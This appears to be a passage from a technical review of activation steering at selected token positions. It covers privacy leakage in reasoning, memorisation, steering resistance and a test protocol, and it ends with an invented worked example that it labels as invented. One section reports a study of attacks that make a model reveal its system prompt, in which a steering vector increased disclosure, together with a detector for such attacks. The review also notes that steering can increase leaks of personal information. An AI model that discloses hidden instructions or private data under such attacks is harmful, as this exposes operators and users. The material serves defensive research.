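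A feature can also affect copying through attention. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that a feature may change how strongly later positions attend to its token without corresponding to any recognisable input or output token. Such a feature on the prompt's copy of "nora" could help the model find the address, and neither score would detect it.

### Steering only the last prompt token

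Two experiments steer only the last prompt token. In both, the prompt contains the private information, which is not specifically an email address.

In *SALT*, Batra, Tillman and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from mentioning private details in their step-by-step reasoning. Their test scenarios give an assistant simulated user data, only some of which is appropriate to share. They computed a vector from the difference in activations at the last prompt token between cases that leaked and cases that did not. They then added it at that same token in the final transformer block, only during the prefill, with a strength chosen on separate examples. In 2,912 test cases, they used GPT-4o mini to judge whether the reasoning leaked and how good the final answer was.

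| Model | Cases with a leak, unsteered | Cases with a leak, steered | Relative change | Answer quality, unsteered | Answer quality, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 72.7% | 59.5% | −18.2% | 0.812 | 0.843 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.5% | 31.6% | −17.9% | 0.758 | 0.710 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 7.7% | 5.3% | −31.2% | 0.106 | 0.109 |

Elsewhere the paper summarises these results as 13–22% less leakage with under 5% loss of quality, but in the table Llama lost 6.3% of its answer quality and the smallest model's leaks fell by 31%. The smallest model's answers were so poor that its low leak rate is weak evidence about steering. QwQ still leaked in well over half of the cases after steering.

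The reductions are surprising if the edit comes after the final block, because the edit can directly change only the first word of the reasoning. It can affect a private detail hundreds of words later only through that word. This is possible, since Sinii and colleagues found that a single opening word could noticeably improve a model's maths. But the method adds the same vector for every prompt, so it would have to reduce leaks by favouring much the same opening words each time.

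Two other explanations are possible. If the edit comes before the attention step in the final block, that block stores a changed key and value, which all later tokens can attend to. Or the code may repeat the edit at every decoding step, where the newest token is always the last one, which would steer the whole reply. Both could be tested by forcing the steered model to begin with the same word as the unsteered one. If the edit acts only after the final block and only during the prefill, the two runs should then be identical.

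Batra and colleagues also looked for neurons whose activations at the last prompt token differed between leaking and non-leaking cases. Such neurons were most common at layers 18–22 of 32 in Llama and 49–51 of 64 in QwQ. Steering at those layers would let the edit enter the cache, but they steered only at the last layer.

A second experiment steers the same position in the middle of the model. In *The Model's Tell*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that try to make Llama 3.1 8B reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions it receives before the user's message. They counted an attack as successful if the reply recovered at least half of the hidden text. They took the mean activation at the last prompt token for successful attacks and subtracted the mean for failed ones. They then added multiples of this vector at the same token, at about layer 20 of 32, and did not steer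 later tokens.

Without steering, replies of up to 256 tokens recovered an average of 53% of the hidden text under attack and 18% for ordinary questions. Adding the vector generally raised recovery, and subtracting it generally lowered it. One edit at the last prompt token can therefore influence how much a model discloses over a long reply. At that layer, the edit could work through both the cache and the generated text. The experiment did not measure steering's effect on the quality of ordinary answers.

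Whether a model reveals its system prompt may depend largely on a decision to comply or refuse at the start of the reply. The model may mention Nora's email address in the third paragraph of a helpful answer without any such decision, so this result may not apply to email addresses.

The steering experiment was a check on a detector that could also be useful on its own. The detector appends a sentence such as "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt" and uses the probabilities the model assigns to the words in that sentence to judge whether the user's message is an attack. On a separate collection of attacks, it caught 96.3% while wrongly flagging 5% of harmless messages, and it added about 10 milliseconds per request. A detector like this could restrict an edit with serious drawbacks to suspicious prompts. It would have to be adapted for email addresses, and it would not help when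 an ordinary request leads to a leak.

### Steering only where the model recalls something

Another way to limit the cost is to choose positions within the text. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), Zhang, Shang and Li look for the tokens where a model depends on memorised text. They compare it with a reference model that knows the same kind of text but has had less exposure to the particular passages:

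ω = log p(token, model) − log p(token, reference model)

If the model gives a digit of nv4471 a probability of 0.98 and the reference model gives it 0.1, ω is about 2.3. If they give ".com" probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98, ω is only 0.01. The model is confident about both tokens, but only the digit stands out as memorised. Across twelve model-dataset combinations, the top tenth of positions accounted for 30–89% of the total positive difference.

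They use the reference model only to prepare two directions, u and v. As the target model runs, the edit at one chosen layer is

h ← h − β(u · h)v if |u · h| > ε, and no change otherwise

The direction u detects states like those at the high-ω positions, and v lowers the probability of the memorised token. The experiments on personal information used a threshold ε chosen so that the edit would act at about 10% of positions in a sample of text.

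In small language models trained to memorise particular sequences, this selective edit stopped all exact reproduction, so most positions did not need steering. Applying the same edit at every token also stopped it, but left perplexity 2.4 to 4.1 points higher. The results were weaker for personal information that Qwen2.5 7B had learned through fine-tuning. The stricter version in the table acts only from the second consecutive position above the threshold.

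| Copies of each record in the training data | Measure | No steering | Selective edit | Stricter selective edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Records reproduced in full | 77% | 1% | 35% |
| 3 | Utility score | 0.610 | 0.220 | 0.467 |
| 8 | Records reproduced in full | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| 8 | Utility score | 0.600 | 0.473 | 0.570 |

With three copies of a record in the training data, the selective edit prevented almost every full reproduction but reduced the utility score by nearly two-thirds. With eight copies, it failed on most records. Choosing positions well does not guarantee that the defence will preserve utility, and repetition in training can make a record much harder to suppress.

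Waiting for a second position also lets the first memorised token through, which is a drawback for short strings. In one dataset, 61% of the stretches with positive ω were a single token long. The version that waits did somewhat better on ordinary text. When Zhang, Shang and Li adjusted both versions to act equally often in Pythia 2.8B, it reduced exact reproduction by 49.0 points and the other by 45.4. Neither result shows whether steering the chosen positions would work better on personal information than steering the same number of random ones.

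### Does the direction matter?

One wrong token is enough to break a memorised string. A defence may therefore succeed because it disturbs the model, whatever its steering vector represents. Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025) tested this in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*. In 100 experiments, they asked Gemma 2 9B for the opening lines of 40 famous novels and steered it with random SAE features at layer 9, 20 or 31. Their formula does not single out any token, so they presumably applied the edit throughout the text.

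Recall dropped markedly once the strength exceeded about 50 in either direction, and no feature was especially effective. The measure of recall was the longest sequence of words that the reply shared, in order, with the real opening. Nonsense counts as a success by that measure, and strong steering at layer 9 often produced nonsense. Steering at later layers did less harm. When the model paraphrased sentences, its score for similarity in meaning fell from 59.4 to 50.3 with steering at layer 31 and to 42.2 at layer 9. Perplexity roughly doubled on average.

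A small student project in December 2025 found something similar for email addresses and phone numbers from the Enron emails. It used gradients to find 759 neurons in GPT-Neo 1.3B that contributed to leaks, measuring their contribution just before the private string began. It then compared a steering vector with random noise on those neurons. A third method, spectral editing of activations (SEA), keeps the parts of an activation that vary with harmless versions of a text and removes those that vary with the leaking version. The project measured leakage by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1/rank for each correct token, so a token the model ranks first counts as 1 and one it ranks tenth counts as 0.1.

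| Edit | Change in mean reciprocal rank | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.61 |
| Steering vector | −43.2% | 10.11 |
| Random noise | −42.9% | 10.37 |
| SEA | −65.6% | 13.21 |

Random noise did about as well as the steering vector. The project did not try noise on randomly chosen neurons, which might have worked too, so this result doesn't show that finding the right neurons matters more than finding the right direction. Perplexity is also a poor measure of harm to the model, because the project calculated it on the same passages, private strings included. Making those strings less likely raises perplexity even if the model is otherwise unharmed. On a version of Qwen3 8B fine-tuned on the Enron emails, SEA reduced the mean reciprocal rank by only 6.4%.

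The direction clearly matters in other cases. Subtracting and adding the same vector moved disclosure of the system prompt in opposite directions, whereas random noise would not be expected to make a model reveal more. *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models* shows that steering can also increase leaks of personal information.

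## When does the locality assumption fail, and how can one test it?

Steering a few chosen tokens can fail because the model no longer uses information from those tokens, other tokens carry the same information, the model recomputes it at later tokens, or the model corrects its own reply partway through. Experiments have found evidence for each cause. A badly chosen steering strength can produce much the same results as any of them, so a test of positions must rule that out too.

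### The model has already copied the information

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, asked three models with 6 or 7 billion parameters questions such as "What is the capital of Italy?". They replaced the activation at "Italy" with the activation at "France" from another prompt. This changed the answer from "Rome" to "Paris" in earlier layers but had no effect in the top third of the layers, apparently because the model had already moved the relevant information to later tokens.

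The cutoff depends on the task. In another test, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz replaced the activations of all earlier tokens with random vectors. The models could still name capitals when the replacement was limited to roughly the top 30% of layers, but a maths model could still do single-digit sums only when it was limited to the top 10%. When the answer had to come word for word from a passage, two of the three models never fully recovered. Copying a string may require a model to read from the prompt until later layers, so edits to the prompt's activations would work in more layers.

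The cutoff can also come early. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B requests such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". From about layer 4, the model stored the requested length at "-word", the token after the number. Patching that token with its activation from a request for a shorter sentence made the model ready to end the sentence sooner. After layer 18 of 80, the same patch had almost no effect. A probe might still find the length at "-word" in later layers, but the model no longer uses it there.

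*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports a similar shift in a 34-token prompt. In layers 0–19, patching had its effect at the tokens that state the goal, and in layers 20–35 it had its effect at the last token. *Line of Sight* (2025) likewise finds that steering the image tokens of a vision-language model works less well in deeper layers, and that setting them to zero after layer 12 hardly affects the output's coherence.

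A token is therefore a good target only up to a certain layer, and one successful patch does not show which layer that is. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) explains that if a patch at the original token works, either the information has not yet moved to later tokens or the last token reads it directly from the original token. Finding the limit requires repeating the test at each layer.

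### Several tokens carry it

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, showed Qwen3-VL 8B a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and asked for "the letter inside the star". The model works out which panel to read at the word "star", and a group of 16 attention heads carries the result to the colon where the answer begins. Gandikota and colleagues patched in what these heads read from a run in which the answer was in another panel:

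| Tokens whose values the heads read from the other run | Model gives the letter from that panel |
|---|---|
| All earlier tokens | 87.5% |
| The shape word alone | 47.3% |
| The question mark after it | 9.9% |
| Any other single token | at most 0.2% |

The shape word is clearly the best single target, but patching it alone produces only about half of the full effect. The effects of single tokens add up to much less than 87.5%, so some of the information must have an effect only when tokens are patched together. Testing one token at a time would underestimate that effect.

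Repeated strings raise the same problem. Dunefsky and colleagues gave Llama prompts containing two random strings of equal length, followed by a third. The model used the first two to predict where the third would end, and it stored each string's length at its closing delimiter. Patching both delimiters with activations from a prompt with shorter strings made the model predict a third string nearly as short as those. Dunefsky and colleagues did not patch one delimiter alone, so it is unclear whether either can supply the length without the other. If either can, editing only one would change little.

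### Later tokens work it out again

A model cannot keep a running record of its progress by passing it from token to token, because each pass uses up a layer. Gandikota and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL instead rebuilds the record from what it has already written. When several panels contain the requested shape, the model's state at the comma after each letter encodes the place in the image that the list has reached. Copying this state at layer 20 from a comma in one run to the starting colon in another made the model skip a panel in 91% of cases.

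That edit changes the next answer, but at the following comma the model recomputes its position from the letters in the text. An edit at a single reply token may therefore not last unless it changes the text.

Rereading can also make an edit to the prompt last longer. In the sentence-length task, three attention heads at layer 18 attend to "-word" throughout the reply, and their combined output grows as the end of the sentence approaches. An edit at "-word" before that layer can therefore influence every word that follows. An edit to the count at one word of the reply would probably not last, because the model reads the original length from the prompt again at the next word. This is one possible reason reply-only steering had no detectable effect in Yap's agent.

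### The model corrects itself

Some models return to the question while the steering is still on. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain practical tasks and steered every token of the reply towards an unrelated subject. In one example, they asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain how to calculate a probability and steered it with a sparse autoencoder feature for body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation, though it included an irrelevant reference to an optical law.

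They call this endogenous steering resistance, and count it when a reply openly starts again and the last attempt scores higher than the first.

| Condition | Replies that started again | Replies that started again and improved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, steered | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Same, told to get back on track if it goes off topic | 31.7% | 14.8% |
| Same as the first row, with 26 related features switched off | 5.5% | 2.8% |
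| Four smaller models, steered | at most 1.2% | under 1% |

No model restarted in any of the 7,892 replies without steering, and switching off random features did not reduce the rate of restarts. The rates may be too low because they exclude recoveries that the model does not announce. They also vary with steering strength. Resistance was most common slightly below the strength at which first attempts averaged 30 out of 100, and stronger steering tended to produce repetitive text that the model could not recover from.

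Derailed text alone can trigger a restart. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the same model the opening of a derailed reply without steering, it restarted 7–13.5% of the time, compared with 2–3% under steering. About 95% of the unsteered restarts improved the answer, versus about half of the steered ones.

A model steered only at the end of the prompt is in a similar situation once it has written a few sentences. It reads the off-topic text with no new steering, although the edited cache entries remain, so it may recover more easily than a model steered at every token. The experiment doesn't measure how much more easily, because the derailed openings came from replies that the model had gone on to correct, which probably raises the recovery rate.

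Text alone does not seem to explain why a reply stays on topic after the correction. With steering still on, continuations scored 8.7 with no helpful text before them, 30.4 after an on-topic passage of matched length, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. The correction may be more useful context than a generic passage, or the model may also counteract the steering internally.

### The best place to read is often not the best place to edit

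In 2023, researchers editing facts in a model's weights often used causal tracing to choose the layer, as Meng and colleagues had used it to find facts at the end of a name. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested that practice on 652 facts known to GPT-J in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They traced each fact, then tried to overwrite it by editing one layer at a time. At layer 6, the usual choice, editing was slightly less successful for facts that tracing located there more strongly (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

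One reason is that the average editing score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of where the fact was stored. The study doesn't test token positions directly, because it edited weights and used only the largest tracing effect at each layer, whichever token produced it.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, extended the argument to Inference-Time Intervention. In a 7-billion-parameter model, they used probes to choose 16 of the 1,024 attention heads and steered them towards truthful answers. With ordinary steering vectors, the chosen heads worked far better than random ones. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could for each set of heads, the random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to fine-tuning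 the model. Five of the 24 heads they tested one at a time also matched that result.

The original advantage of the chosen heads therefore came largely from how Wang and Veitch had computed the vectors. The same could happen with tokens. If a researcher computes a vector at the last prompt token and then adds it at random tokens, poor results may only show that the vector does not suit those tokens.

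A study of sign errors in mathematics is the closest test of the problem in activation steering. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, looked at solutions where a model wrote a wrong plus or minus sign and otherwise calculated correctly. They knew exactly which token produced the sign, and measured how each layer contributed to it. They then subtracted a "minus" direction at that token in a few late layers. These are the results for determinants, a standard calculation on a grid of numbers:

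| Model | Errors where support for the written sign peaked in the last quarter of layers | Minus signs flipped in wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 72% | 39% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 80% | 28% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 35% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 95% | 34% |
| Phi-4 14B | 97% | 3% |

Phi-4 had the clearest location but hardly responded to steering. A random vector of the same size flipped one sign in 923 across all models and both tasks, so general disturbance does not explain the successes of steering. In the second task, integration by parts, steering flipped 81% of signs in Llama but 4% in Phi-4.

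Agarwal and colleagues suggest that steering works on layers that always push toward a minus sign and fails on layers that amplify whichever sign the model has already chosen. Their own results don't fit this well, because Llama had the clearest amplifier and was easier to steer than Qwen, which had the clearest fixed push. Redundancy better explains the Phi-4 result. About 15 of its layers help write the sign, and on determinants the wrong sign typically led the right one by 17.8 logits.

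Steering also changed solutions that were already correct. On determinants in Llama, it broke 95% of the correct minus signs and none of the 72 correct plus signs, so the vector removed minus signs whether they were right or wrong. If only the errors had been tested, the vector would have looked like a way to repair mistakes.

A weak trial edit may predict steering outcomes better than a map of where information is located. In *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026), such maps added little to predictions of steering outcomes, whereas the response to a weak edit predicted the response to stronger ones fairly well. The average AUROC, the probability of ranking a random success above a random failure, was 0.80–0.83 in three models.

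### One strength for every set of tokens compares nothing fairly

Gao and colleagues found that the last prompt token can tolerate at least ten times the steering strength that the whole prompt can. If both are tested at the same strength, steering only the last token might therefore seem useless at 5, while steering the whole prompt would seem a bad choice at 50.

In these experiments, increasing the steering strength generally raised the share of replies that expressed the concept up to a peak, then lowered it as the text became incoherent. At a shared strength, one set of tokens can be below its peak while another is past it. Gao and colleagues therefore gave each set its own range of strengths, divided into 25 steps. For Gemma 2B, the steps were 0.2 for the whole prompt and 2 for its last token.

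Even with separate tuning, a vector may do something different at a higher strength. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, November 2026) describes a single trained vector that steers for four different tasks at four different strengths. Each strength brings out only one of the tasks. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered for their own task, but their sum steered for an unrelated third task.

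The rule for trading positions against strength relies on the idea that a longer vector always means more of the same concept, and these results undermine that idea. If a vector makes text polite at a strength of 3 but does something else at 50, there may be no strength at which adding it only at the last prompt token reproduces the effect of adding it across the whole prompt.

Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, so the experiments show that this behavior is possible but don't measure how often it occurs with ordinary vectors. Hewitt replies that differences in means are no more natural than trained vectors. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) provides some opposing evidence that each layer responds almost linearly to small changes around the activations a model normally reaches. Both findings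 can be true if the behavior Hewitt found begins only when the changes are large. Steering at a single token would then be more likely to cause it, because it usually needs a larger change.

### A test protocol

Skifstad and colleagues steer only the last token and call the choice of the best subset of positions "combinatorial, model-dependent, and largely heuristic". Even a 20-token prompt has more than a million subsets, so a test can compare only a few. A reasonable protocol has seven steps.

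1. **Use nested sets.** One series is the last prompt token, the last four, the whole prompt, and the prompt with the reply. Each set contains the one before it, so any change comes from the added tokens and their tuning. If a patching map points to other tokens, they can form another set.
2. **Tune each set separately.** Each set needs its own layer and strength, and its own vector if training produces the vector. The final results should come from new examples. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) does this by choosing the layer and strength on some concepts and scoring the rest. Every set should also meet the same minimum standard of quality.
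3. **Test sufficiency and necessity.** Steer the chosen tokens alone, then steer every token except those.
4. **Add two controls.** Put a random vector of the same length at the chosen tokens. Then steer the same number of randomly chosen tokens, tuned as carefully as the chosen ones.
5. **Include long prompts.** On prompts of about 1,000 tokens, four-token edits lost much of their effect in the smaller models that Bao and colleagues tested.
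6. **Measure quality, and look at individual prompts.** *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* recommends small versions of standard benchmarks and perplexity on good text. Hitting the target is not enough, since strong steering can force a model into the right language while also making it repeat itself or drift off the subject, as *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports.
7. **Write down the predictions first.** Agarwal and colleagues fixed their pass marks before they scored the final data, and reported that 23 of 29 predictions passed.

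Averages in step 6 can hide large differences between individual answers. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions. The average effect was in the intended direction, but about a third of individual answers moved the other way, ranging from 3% to 50% across sets.

The two runs in step 3 have four possible outcomes:

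| Chosen tokens alone | All the other tokens | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Fails | The chosen tokens are sufficient and necessary |
| Works | Works | The chosen tokens are one of several options |
| Fails | Works | The chosen tokens are the wrong ones, or the edit comes too late there |
| Fails | Fails | If steering everything works, the tokens must be steered together |

### A worked example with invented results

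Suppose a researcher wants a model to mention the sea, and thinks steering the last four prompt tokens is enough. The numbers in this table are invented. Each success rate comes from 200 new prompts, and a reply counts as a success only if it is coherent. Accuracy comes from 1,000 benchmark questions. The researcher tuned the steering strengths separately for long prompts.

| Tokens steered | Best strength, short prompts | Success, short prompts | Success at strength 3, short prompts | Success, long prompts | Accuracy |
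|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4% | – | 4% | 80% |
| Last four prompt tokens | 30 | 72% | 10% | 31% | 77% |
| Four random prompt tokens | 30 | 38% | 6% | 12% | 77% |
| Whole prompt | 4 | 75% | 61% | 70% | 73% |
| Prompt and reply | 3 | 78% | 78% | 76% | 70% |
| Prompt and reply, without the last four prompt tokens | 3 | 77% | 77% | 75% | 70% |
| Last four prompt tokens, random vector | 30 | 5% | 4% | 4% | 78% |

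With samples of this size, two success rates need to differ by about 9 or 10 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and two accuracies by about 4 points.

At a shared strength of 3, steering only the last four tokens would have looked almost useless, at 10% against 78% for steering all tokens. With separately tuned strengths, it reaches 72%. The remaining 6-point gap could be due to chance, but the true gap could also be as large as about 15 points. On short prompts, steering the last four tokens produces most of the effect and reduces accuracy less than steering all tokens.

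The four tokens are not necessary, because steering all the others works just as well, so the results give no reason to think that the model keeps the idea of the sea there. The choice of tokens still matters when only four are steered, since four random ones reach just 38%. Steering with a random vector has no effect, so the direction matters too.

On long prompts, steering only the four tokens is not enough. Steering the whole prompt raises success from 31% to 70%, and steering the reply as well brings no clear further gain. In this example, the four-token edit falls short mainly because it leaves the rest of the prompt unsteered, so a researcher could try steering more prompt tokens before steering the reply.

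The table does not show whether the effect reached later words through the cache or through the text. The results also do not extend to keeping something, such as an email address, out of a reply, which requires an edit to block every route.
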